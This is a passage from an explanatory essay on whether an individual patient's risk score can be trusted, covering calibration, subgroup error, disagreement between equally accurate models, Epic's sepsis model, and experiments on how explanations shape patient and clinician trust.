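Dawid denies that there are objective individual risks, but he still thinks some estimates are better than others. Suppose it rains every second day, and every evening a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain the next day. He is calibrated, since it rains on half the days. But anyone who checks only the odd-numbered days will find that it rained on all of them. A stricter test checks his forecasts on every set of days that someone could pick out using the information he had. Dawid showed in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts get closer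 together as the series goes on.

This result is impressive, but it holds only in the long run, so it never fixes the risk of one particular person. Also, no general method guarantees forecasts good enough to pass. Still, the result gives a useful sense in which the woman's 18% could be right or wrong. The figure could be right if the doctor knows only four things about her. If the doctor knows a fifth, another figure may be right, and Dawid says that the doctor should then use the fuller information. This works even if the future of the woman's heart is already determined, because nobody has the information that would turn her risk into 0 or 100%.

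### Right on average and wrong for women

The woman's model doesn't use the patient's sex. Suppose that researchers follow 1,000 patients with a score of 18% for five years:

| | Patients | Went into hospital | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Men | 600 | 132 | 22% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

At this score, the model appears perfectly calibrated when women and men are checked together, because its errors for the two groups cancel out. But it overestimates the women's risk by half. If the woman would take the new tablet only at a risk above 15%, this overestimate would lead her to the wrong decision.

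The remedy is to check calibration separately for women and for any other group that might differ, but the check is less informative for smaller groups. If only 25 of the patients with a score of 18% had been women, and three of them had gone into hospital, the observed rate would again be 12%. With so few women, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 3% and 31%, so nobody could tell whether the model was wrong for them.

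Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that estimates are less certain for people who were poorly represented in the data used to build the model, including anyone with a rare combination of characteristics. A single percentage does not show this uncertainty. Dawid points out that a forecaster who uses every detail about a person might give a much sharper answer, but such forecasts are harder to make valid, so it can be sensible to use only a few simple facts.

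### Equally good models, different risks

Another model that is just as good overall might give the woman a different score. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, using the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England. The patients were aged 25 to 84, had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken a statin. The researchers compared 19 techniques for predicting the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, including QRISK3, neural networks and random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees.

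The models ranked patients about equally well, with C-statistics of about 0.87. But for patients with a QRISK3 risk of around 10%, one random forest predicted risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and one neural network between 2.4% and 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below that threshold with another model. Predictions were mostly similar for low-risk patients and varied most for high-risk patients, whose treatment decisions are more likely to depend on the score.

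Some of this gap is error. Many patients move to another practice before the ten years are up, which statisticians call censoring. Several of the machine-learning models counted a patient who left after three years as having stayed healthy for all ten, so their estimates were too low. The neural network's risks were almost never higher than QRISK3's, as one would expect if it was underestimating risk. The 19 models that gave these answers were therefore not equally sound.

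But underestimation doesn't fully explain the differences, because the predicted risks of patients with the same QRISK3 score did not all fall by a similar amount. When Li and colleagues removed the patients who had left early, the sizes of the risks changed but the variation between models remained. Even the same type of model gave a patient different risks when they built it with different software packages.

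Dawid's result helps to interpret this. Nearly all of these models used the same predictors. People with the same values for every predictor have a single rate of disease as a group, so if two models give them different risks, at least one is miscalibrated for them, however good its overall figures are. Models with different inputs can disagree without either being wrong. For example, one model could give the woman 18% without using her sex, and another could give her 12% using it.

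Disagreement can also arise by chance, depending on which patients were in the original data. Riley and Collins, in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, warn that small datasets produce unstable models. In one of their simulations, which Riley and colleagues reproduce, they invented a population in which they knew each person's true risk, then built models from random samples of it. With small samples, the estimates for the same person could cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The estimates were much steadier with samples of 5,000.

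Developers who have only one real dataset can imitate this by bootstrapping. They draw patients from the dataset at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new dataset of the same size. They rebuild the model from it, repeat the process many times, and look at how much one patient's estimated risk varies. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting the result as an uncertainty interval. CRASH, an online calculator for patients with head injuries, already gives one. For an invented 54-year-old, it puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is high, so the doctor learns roughly the same thing from any of them. An interval from 8% to 89% would be a reason to set the score aside.

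But an interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty from which patients happened to be sampled, and there is good evidence that this can be the smaller part of the total. Barreñada and colleagues built models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, always from the same six predictors. They varied the type of model, how they handled missing values, how the tumour was measured, and which hospital supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They drew 100 random samples for each of the 594 combinations and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven.

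When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything else varied too, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99. On average, 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of the 10% treatment threshold from the majority. The models' average discrimination and calibration barely differed from those of the preferred approach.

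The 39-point range shouldn't be applied to the woman's 18%, because more than a third of these tumours were malignant and ranges are wider when the outcome is common. The larger training sets consisted of artificial patients modelled on real ones, and a model trained in Malmö isn't an obvious choice for a patient in Leuven. But most clinics see only one model and don't know which of the other 593 combinations its developers might reasonably have chosen, so a narrow interval around 18% could make a patient more confident than she should be.

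Some of this instability is avoidable. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building the repeated resampling into the training of a neural network so that its predictions vary less. This may help with neural networks, but it can't remove a difference in how two hospitals measure tumours. Barreñada and colleagues also mention withholding a prediction when it is less informative than data on 10 similar patients. That threshold is lenient, since two admissions among 10 patients are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

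Despite this, Barreñada and colleagues still consider prediction models acceptable. They argue that if treating people according to a model improves health across a population, that is sufficient reason to use it, even if another equally useful model would select different people for treatment. This is close to the view that proven accuracy is enough, and it seems right as a defence of the clinic's policy. But it gives the woman no reason to believe 18% rather than the 13% another model might have given her. Barreñada and colleagues partly accept this, since they want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment with patients.

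### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example of a model that did worse in new hospitals than in its developers' tests. By 2021, more than half of US hospitals were using Epic's patient-record software. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company developed the model with data on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

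In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's C-statistic (area under the curve) was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic and the researchers were partly measuring different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. In a statement reported by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have been appropriate for doctors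 and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't change the 0.63, because that figure measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

Michigan's poor result was not just bad luck. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47 to 0.83. Because the same software was useless in one place and good in another, a particular hospital could have learned very little from its average result.

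In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. The first version had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score partly reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

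This is an improvement, but results still varied a great deal between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared how well the model ranked patients in groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major unexplained differences. But they didn't report calibration for each group, so their audit couldn't have revealed an error like the one in the table of women and men. They also didn't study whether the new version saved lives. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version as of August 2025.

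A hospital can find out within months whether a sepsis model works there, because sepsis develops in hours or days. A long-term score like the woman's, which covers five years, can only be fully tested on patients scored years ago. Her clinic could apply the model to its own records from 2021 and check who had been admitted to hospital by 2026, but the results would mostly reflect the treatments of those years.

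### What her doctor could tell her

The woman's doctor could answer "that number is about other people" by telling her more about those people. With invented results, the answer might go like this:

"You're right, it is about other people. The hospital tested the score on 40,000 patients in this region, using their records from 2021 and counting admissions up to this year. Of the 600 women in their fifties with scores close to yours, 90 went into hospital with heart failure. That's 15 in 100, so the score tends to be a bit high for women your age. Because there were only 600 women, the real figure could be from 12 to 18 in 100. We also tried another score that did equally well in the same test, and it puts your risk at 13 in 100."

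The patient learns from this who took part in the test, where and when it happened, how large the error was for people like her, and how much another sound model's estimate would differ. It doesn't explain how the model works. It partly supports her doubt, since 18% seems too high, but every figure is well above the average of 8%, so it doesn't support her view that the whole idea is absurd.

If the woman would take the tablet at any risk above 10%, all of these figures lead to the same decision, so the range may matter little. If her threshold is 15%, the figures lead to different decisions, which is a good reason to do an ultrasound scan first. The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to hear about the uncertainty in their own predictions, though people who join such groups may be more interested in statistics than most patients. One member recalled a consultant's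 "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been, but accepted that some patients would rather not know.

The patient's doctor may well not have all this information. "Nobody has tested it here" is still a useful answer, because it gives her a reason to put less weight on the score. The comparison with another model is probably the hardest item to supply, since someone has to establish that the other model is sound. A second score from a free website, which nobody has tested on similar patients, would only add confusion.

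### Her own future

None of these checks can show whether the woman will go into hospital. The doctor's range of 12% to 18% describes how well the hospital knows the admission rate among women like her. If the hospital tested more women, the range would narrow, but her own future would be just as uncertain. Dawid makes a similar point about a paper by Hart and colleagues, which imagines a card player with a 75% chance of winning each deal. They calculated that over 10,000 deals his success rate would almost certainly be between 74% and 76%, but that for a single deal the margin of error ran from 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the player either wins or loses a single deal, so no such interval usefully describes what can happen to him.

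Even waiting wouldn't settle the argument. Suppose the woman stays out of hospital for five years. That was 82% likely if her risk was 18%, and 92% likely if it was 8%, so it only slightly supports her view. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 53%. If she did go into hospital, the same person should give the higher figure a probability of about 69%, which is far from proof. Among 1,000 people with her score, though, the two risks would be easy to tell apart, because about 180 people would be admitted at the higher risk and about 80 at the lower.

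## Experiments with patients and lay people

Suppose the doctor goes through the list of stated factors with the 58-year-old, and she says, "Oh, now I see." She may only feel that she understands the score, or she may be able to say correctly what the numbers mean. She may trust the score more, or she may have become better at judging whether it is right. A clinic would like all four, but an explanation can achieve one without the others, and only the last directly helps her decide whether to believe the 18%.

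Researchers have measured each of these outcomes in experiments. Nearly all the participants were volunteers who judged somebody else's case or pretended to be a patient. People may think differently about a score when it concerns their own heart, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a clinic.

### Good reasons for a wrong answer

The largest experiment on explanations was about skin cancer, not heart disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical background to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without an AI model's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

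Participants each saw one of four displays, assigned at random. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. The other three added either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer. The change depended heavily on whether the AI was right (figures in percentage points):

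| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from a December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the lead author then put the effects of the written reasons at about 13% and 21%, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

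The figure was probably higher when the AI was wrong (21.1, versus 13.4 when it was right) because many more people disagreed with it and so could change their minds, not because they found it more convincing. If people are right about 70% of the time on their own, 70% disagree with the AI when it is wrong, but only 30% disagree when it is right.

It is more useful to compare the first row with the last. Adding written reasons made the AI's influence about 1.6 times as strong when it was right and 1.4 times as strong when it was wrong. The reasons pulled people towards the AI's answer, but they don't seem to have helped much in telling good answers from bad ones. (These ratios are rough. The extra loss from written reasons, compared with the prediction alone, was only just statistically significant, and the overall differences between the four displays were not.)

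The language model rarely invented features that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The language model was given this wrong prediction and supported it by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person looking at an uneven mole would find the sentence reasonable.

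Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written reasons persuaded people more than heat maps or similar photographs did, especially among low-quality explanations. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. That may be because such explanations are hard to contradict, since almost any mole has a border that someone could call irregular.

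The AI raised people's average confidence by only about 1.5 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports that people became more confident in their wrong answers. People who have read a fluent explanation therefore can't rely on how certain they feel to warn them that something is wrong.

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Relying on this AI was not foolish in general, because someone who always copied it would have been right 83.3% of the time, more often than the participants were with its help. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they answered correctly only where the AI was correct. Before seeing its predictions, these people had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. They had more to gain from following the AI and were less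 able to notice its mistakes.

GPT-4V is now an old model, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have led it to sound confident. An explanation that expressed uncertainty might have misled fewer people.

### Physicians with a similar tool

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they used it.

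Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, but a group that is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise protects people from the AI's errors. Better evidence is that 320 medical students did the same task and relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians' first diagnoses were still right only about a third of the time, so their independence must often have kept them from putting a correct suggestion first.

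The physicians' accuracy rose least with written reasons, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference could easily be due to chance. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons than without any AI, which is roughly the opposite of what happened to lay people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%.

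The lead author interprets this to mean that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence. This seems plausible, and it suggests that the woman's doctor should check a computer-written explanation before passing it on. The woman knows a lot about her own life but has little basis for judging a sentence about diuretics and fluid retention.

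### Guessing before the AI does

Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's prediction before answering, and the other half answered first. Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the prediction first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but their results provide weaker evidence for this. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group.

Seeing the AI's diagnosis first seemed to make more people defer to it. The share who deferred rose by about 8 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who received written reasons. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

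Their measure of deference is crude, though. With two wrong predictions per person, a physician who was right 11.5% of the time and ignored the AI would still miss both cases about 78% of the time (0.885²) and would count as deferential. Because of random assignment, the difference between the two orders is still somewhat informative, but the label doesn't reliably identify people who deferred. Asking for a guess first takes almost no effort anyway, so the woman's doctor could ask what she thinks her risk is, and why, before mentioning 18%.

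### "AI" and "risk calculator"

A patient's trust may depend partly on what the doctor calls the model. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 American adults from an online panel to imagine six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. Each recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. The researchers randomly matched sources to decisions, and each participant saw every source twice.

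Compared with the calculator, AI reduced the odds that people would trust the recommendation, rather than distrust it, by 41%. It reduced the odds that they would be likely to follow it, rather than unlikely, by only 16%. For example, if 80% of the people with a definite view would trust the recommendation when the doctor used a calculator, and 80% would expect to follow it, then with AI about 70% would trust it and about 77% would expect to follow it.

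People trusted the doctor alone most. But when Rossi and colleagues asked which arrangement they preferred, the doctor with a calculator came first in every scenario except depression, with 46% to 54% of the choices, while AI got about a fifth.

Rossi and colleagues had told all participants beforehand that a risk calculator's predictions are easy to explain because it uses simple maths, and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used to make a prediction". This is true of many AI systems, but because participants were told it, the study can't separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of unexplained predictions. Rossi and colleagues accept that their definitions probably influenced the results. No participant saw an actual score or an explanation of one.

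The woman's four-term formula fits their definition of a risk calculator. Her doctor called it "a computer model" but could just as accurately have called it a calculator. The survey suggests she might then have trusted it more, even though the formula and its record would be the same.

The doctor's recommendation seems to have mattered more than the choice of tool. In the heart failure scenario, the doctor proposed sending the patient home from the emergency room because the predicted risk was low. The odds that people would be likely to follow this advice were 76% lower than in a scenario about treating a relative for sepsis. The scenarios differ in several ways, but many people may find it harder to accept a reassuring prediction when going home could be dangerous.

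People could also describe their concerns in their own words. The researchers classified 100 of the 1,172 answers about AI as concerns about accuracy and errors, and only 21 as concerns about transparency. Each answer got just one label, so some people may have cared about both. Still, this is some evidence that patients who worry about a prediction often worry that it is wrong.

### Which facts win trust

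Patients could hear many facts about a model besides the reasons for their own result. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested eight kinds of information on 340 American patients. They invented labels for a smartwatch that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For each of 16 pairs of labels, participants chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use.

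Regulatory approval made people 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device. High rather than low accuracy increased the likelihood by 17 points, a statement that the patient's own doctor had verified the results increased it by 16, and information about what the device added to usual care increased it by 14. When people chose which device to use, the doctor's involvement had the largest effect, at 18 points.

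Labels saying the device had been tested on outside patients, instead of only on the developers' own, raised trust by less than 3 points. This is a little alarming, since external validation is the main protection against a badly calibrated model. But the comparison with approval isn't quite fair, because every label mentioned some kind of validation, while the approval statement was either present or absent. Few people would know without being told why it matters whose patients the developers used.

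High accuracy increased trust by 22 points among people with high reading health literacy and by 11 points among the others. Patients therefore respond to evidence about performance, though apparently less if they find medical text hard to read. Nearly four in five participants had a university degree, so the effect of accuracy could be smaller among typical patients.

In a second experiment, participants rated labels one at a time. In about 84% of the ratings, they agreed that the label was easy to understand, but the experiment did not test whether they had understood it. Mentioning regulatory approval doubled the odds that participants would agree more strongly that the label gave them all the information they needed, but it had no clear effect on whether they thought the label helped them decide about using the device.

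None of the labels explained an individual result, such as why the watch raised an alarm on a particular day. The experiment therefore can't show whether patients would prefer such an explanation to a record of the model's accuracy.

### Feeling that one understands

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, measured how well participants felt they understood the explanations and also tested their understanding. They used QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and compared SHAP with another feature attribution method, Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 changes one input to a baseline value, leaves the rest alone and measures how far the score moves. With "no" as the baseline for the woman's diuretic, Occlusion-1 would attribute 7 percentage points to it, because changing that input lowers her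 score from 18% to 11%.

Occlusion-1's numbers can be baffling, although the method sounds simpler. One of the invented patients, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing, had an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to the difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to the indigestion. With three smaller factors, the total comes to about 108 points. The total exceeds her risk because the risk was high only when these factors occurred together, so taking away any one of them removes much of it. A patient who added up the list would reasonably mistake this for an error.

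Rago and colleagues analysed the answers of 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw four patients, two with SHAP charts and two with Occlusion-1 explanations, which were shown as charts to half the participants and as text to the other half. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of the text at 6.6, the SHAP charts at 5.6 and the Occlusion-1 charts at 5.5. They also trusted the text more than the SHAP charts (5.4 against 4.8). Since both kinds of Occlusion-1 explanation contained the same numbers, the text format seems to have made people feel that they understood.

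The participants then chose, from four descriptions, what the percentages in the explanation meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical member of the public was right about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1, and neither figure was clearly different from guessing. The medical students did better than chance only with Occlusion-1, at about 39%.

Yet 72% of the public correctly named the most important factor for at least three of the four patients. They could find the largest number without knowing what it measured. The woman might likewise tell her family that the diuretic is the main reason for her score without knowing what "main reason" means.

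Rago and colleagues admit that the test may have been too strict. One description counted as wrong called the percentage the portion of the predicted risk associated with the factor, which is fairly close to what SHAP calculates. The researchers also pooled charts and text for this test, so it can't show whether the text helped people understand. Since everyone received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none.

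A similar gap between felt and tested understanding appears in a study of robots that mix drugs for infusions. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust*, asked 130 online volunteers to imagine needing an infusion that either a pharmacist or a robot had prepared. On seven-point scales, people trusted the pharmacist more (5.8 against 4.8) and felt that they understood the pharmacist's work better (5.2 against 4.4). But on three factual questions about how the work is done, they averaged 1.1 correct answers for the pharmacist and 0.95 for the robot. Each question had three options, so guessing would average 1.

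Trust therefore correlated with a feeling of understanding, though hardly anybody knew the facts. It is less certain that this feeling caused the trust, because people who already trusted pharmacists may have assumed that they understood them. Gong and colleagues also told 200 hospital patients who were having infusions that pharmacists and robots performed about equally well, and 187 still chose the pharmacist. Patients seem able to regard a person as more transparent than a machine when they understand neither, although this study concerned a robot that mixes drugs rather than a risk score.

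### Trying out a risk score

People also sometimes underestimate their own understanding. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, gave 15 people a web page that displayed a risk of type 2 diabetes and the factors behind it. The participants could change the age, weight and smoking status and watch the risk change. They rated their own understanding, and the researchers scored it from interviews. The researchers compared the two scores for nine participants, six of whom understood more than they had thought.

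The group was small, and most participants had a background in science or technology. Some also weren't sure whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it later, or over how many years. A patient who doesn't know whether her 18% covers five years or a lifetime can't use it to decide whether to take a tablet, even if she understands the rest of the page.

Some participants trusted the model less when it contradicted their beliefs. One found that predicted risk rose as weight fell, and wanted to trust the model more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Another lost confidence because smoking seemed to have no effect. They had noticed a real weakness in the page, which changed weight while keeping cholesterol and everything else fixed, and so could easily describe people unlike anyone in the model's original data. One participant planned to look up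 the effect of weight afterwards.

But agreement with one's beliefs is an unreliable test of a model. People using it would catch the asthma rule, but they would miss a plausible mistake like the copied diuretic and reject a surprising result that was true. The woman uses this test when she calls 18% absurd.

The participants used sample data, and Ngai and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study can't show that the web page changed anyone's understanding or behaviour. Several participants complained that the page didn't tell them what to do. One wanted to compare the risk with that of similar people instead of the whole population, which is also the woman's complaint.

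### Trust during a misdiagnosis

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) tracked people's reactions as a diagnosis changed. In the experiment, 80 psychology students played patients with stomach pain who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition but the wrong one. The patient got worse, and after further tests MediBot correctly diagnosed coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten.

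The students were in three groups. One received no explanation. The second had a tutorial at the start about how MediBot reaches a diagnosis and why it may have to revise it. The third saw a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with a short text giving reasons. The weekly explanations raised satisfaction the most around the time when MediBot revised its diagnosis. The tutorial had little effect on satisfaction during those weeks, but students in both groups that received explanations later felt that they better understood why the diagnosis had changed.

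A second experiment, with 113 students, compared no explanation with text alone, text with charts, and text with examples of earlier patients. In the third and fourth weeks, when the treatment was visibly failing, students who saw charts or examples rated MediBot as more accurate and more trustworthy than students who saw no explanation did. By the end, when everybody had the right diagnosis, these differences had disappeared. Text alone was no better than no explanation on most measures. This result is quite unlike those of the skin and cancer experiments, so we can't conclude that written explanations always persuade people best.

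MediBot gave the same diagnoses to all the groups, so an explanation could make it seem more accurate without improving its accuracy. Alam and Mueller see this as a benefit, because a real patient might otherwise abandon a system that was reasoning well from the information it had. This is fair, since a sensible diagnosis can turn out to be wrong. But MediBot was still treating the patient for the wrong disease, and a real patient who gave up on it in week three and saw another doctor might have been tested for coeliac disease sooner.

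### Why a persuasive explanation can fail to justify a score

Suppose that a written explanation convinces nine patients out of ten when a score is wrong, and also nine out of ten when it is right. A patient who finds the explanation convincing has then learned nothing about which kind of score she has. In general,

odds that the score is right, once she is convinced = odds beforehand × P(convinced | right) / P(convinced | wrong)

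In the skin experiment, the AI was right about 10 of 12 photographs, so the odds that it was right about any one of them were 5 to 1 before people read its explanation. If people are equally likely to be convinced whether the AI is right or wrong, the odds stay at 5 to 1. Their only reason to believe the AI is then its record, and the paragraph of reasons may make them feel more convinced but gives them no more evidence. An explanation helps justify belief in a score only if it would have been less convincing had the score been wrong.

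Persuasion could still be useful when the model is usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people always reacted this way, written reasons would help on balance with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. A clinic with a well-tested model could therefore defend a persuasive explanation by its results, much as London defends the model itself. But the clinic could also tell patients about the model's record. None of the four displays in the skin experiment included that record, so we don't know whether "it gets five out of six right" would have worked as well as a paragraph about irregular borders.

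If the woman has never taken a diuretic, an explanation that lists one will rightly fail to convince her. But none of these experiments tested whether patients notice such mistakes, because none gave people scores from their own records or planted an error in a record to see who would find it.

A list of factors doesn't help people spot other errors. If 18% is too high for women in general, the list will look just as sensible as it would if the score were right.

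Patients' satisfaction is no safer a guide than their trust. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a scenario study in which people standing in for patients were particularly satisfied with counterfactual explanations. But such an explanation might lead the woman to stop taking her diuretic.

When the woman says "Oh, now I see," her doctor can't tell much about whether she understands, and asking "Does that make sense?" would only get another report of how she feels. The doctor could instead ask her to explain in her own words what the 18% means, and what she would expect to happen to it if the diuretic had been entered by mistake. A good answer to the second question would be that the score would fall but her heart would be the same.

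## Experiments with clinicians

The 58-year-old will probably never see the factors the software gives for her score. Her doctor looks at the score and the factors, decides how far to believe them, and then decides what to tell her. An explanation could still help her indirectly, by helping her doctor tell a sound score from an unsound one or by giving the doctor something true and useful to say. Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which clinicians receive a model's advice with and without reasons. Few test whether clinicians can catch bad advice, and hardly any examine what clinicians then tell a patient.

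### Measuring influence

The usual measure of a model's influence is the weight of advice. A clinician makes an estimate, sees the model's advice and makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the woman's doctor reads her file and guesses that her risk is 10%, then sees the model's 18% and settles on 16%, the weight is (16 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.75. The doctor has moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the doctor adopted it, and a negative weight means the doctor moved away from it. The measure is unreliable when the initial guess is close to the advice, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

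A high weight isn't a good result in itself. If the true rate among women like her is 12%, the doctor's initial guess was off by two points and the final guess by four.

Trust scales are questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". Researchers also measure diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases in which clinicians give the right answer. The most informative experiments measure accuracy separately for cases in which the AI's advice was right and cases in which it was wrong, because overreliance shows up only when the advice is wrong.

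Risk scores are awkward to study in this way because nobody can check whether 16% was the right answer for one woman, the way they can check whether a mole is cancerous. An experiment would have to compare doctors' estimates with what later happened to hundreds of patients. This may be one reason so many of the experiments use scans.

### Advice about blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports one of the clearest effects of explanations. Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients in short written cases, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each format covered six cases, and the researchers varied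 the order.

| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose with each addition. The clinical explanation increased the weight of advice about as much as SHAP had, but it was always added to SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone. Clinicians' average agreement that the system had too much inconsistency fell from 2.5 to 1.8 on a five-point scale when it gave reasons, although the explanations presumably didn't make the advice more consistent.

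The results differed by specialty. Emergency doctors gave the bare result a weight of 0.43 and the fullest version 0.83. Surgeons gave them 0.48 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the surgeons' trust scores rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as everyone else's. There is little sign that they followed the system more, so a trust scale can give quite a different impression from people's decisions.

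Whether the extra acceptance was warranted is a separate question. The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and none of these shows whether the final decisions were better. There is, however, a simple way to work out how much weight a model deserves. If the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, then the final estimates are most accurate when

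weight = C / (C + M)

where C is the clinician's average squared error and M is the model's. When the two are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.5. In that case the clinicians who saw only the result had it about right, and the explanations made their decisions worse. A weight of 0.73 is ideal if C is 2.7 times as large as M, and then the explanations helped.

Weights of 0.50 and 0.73 can't both be right for the same model. An explanation could still be useful at any average weight if it led clinicians to follow good advice and ignore bad advice, but we can't tell from an average whether it did.

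### Guessing the age of a fetus

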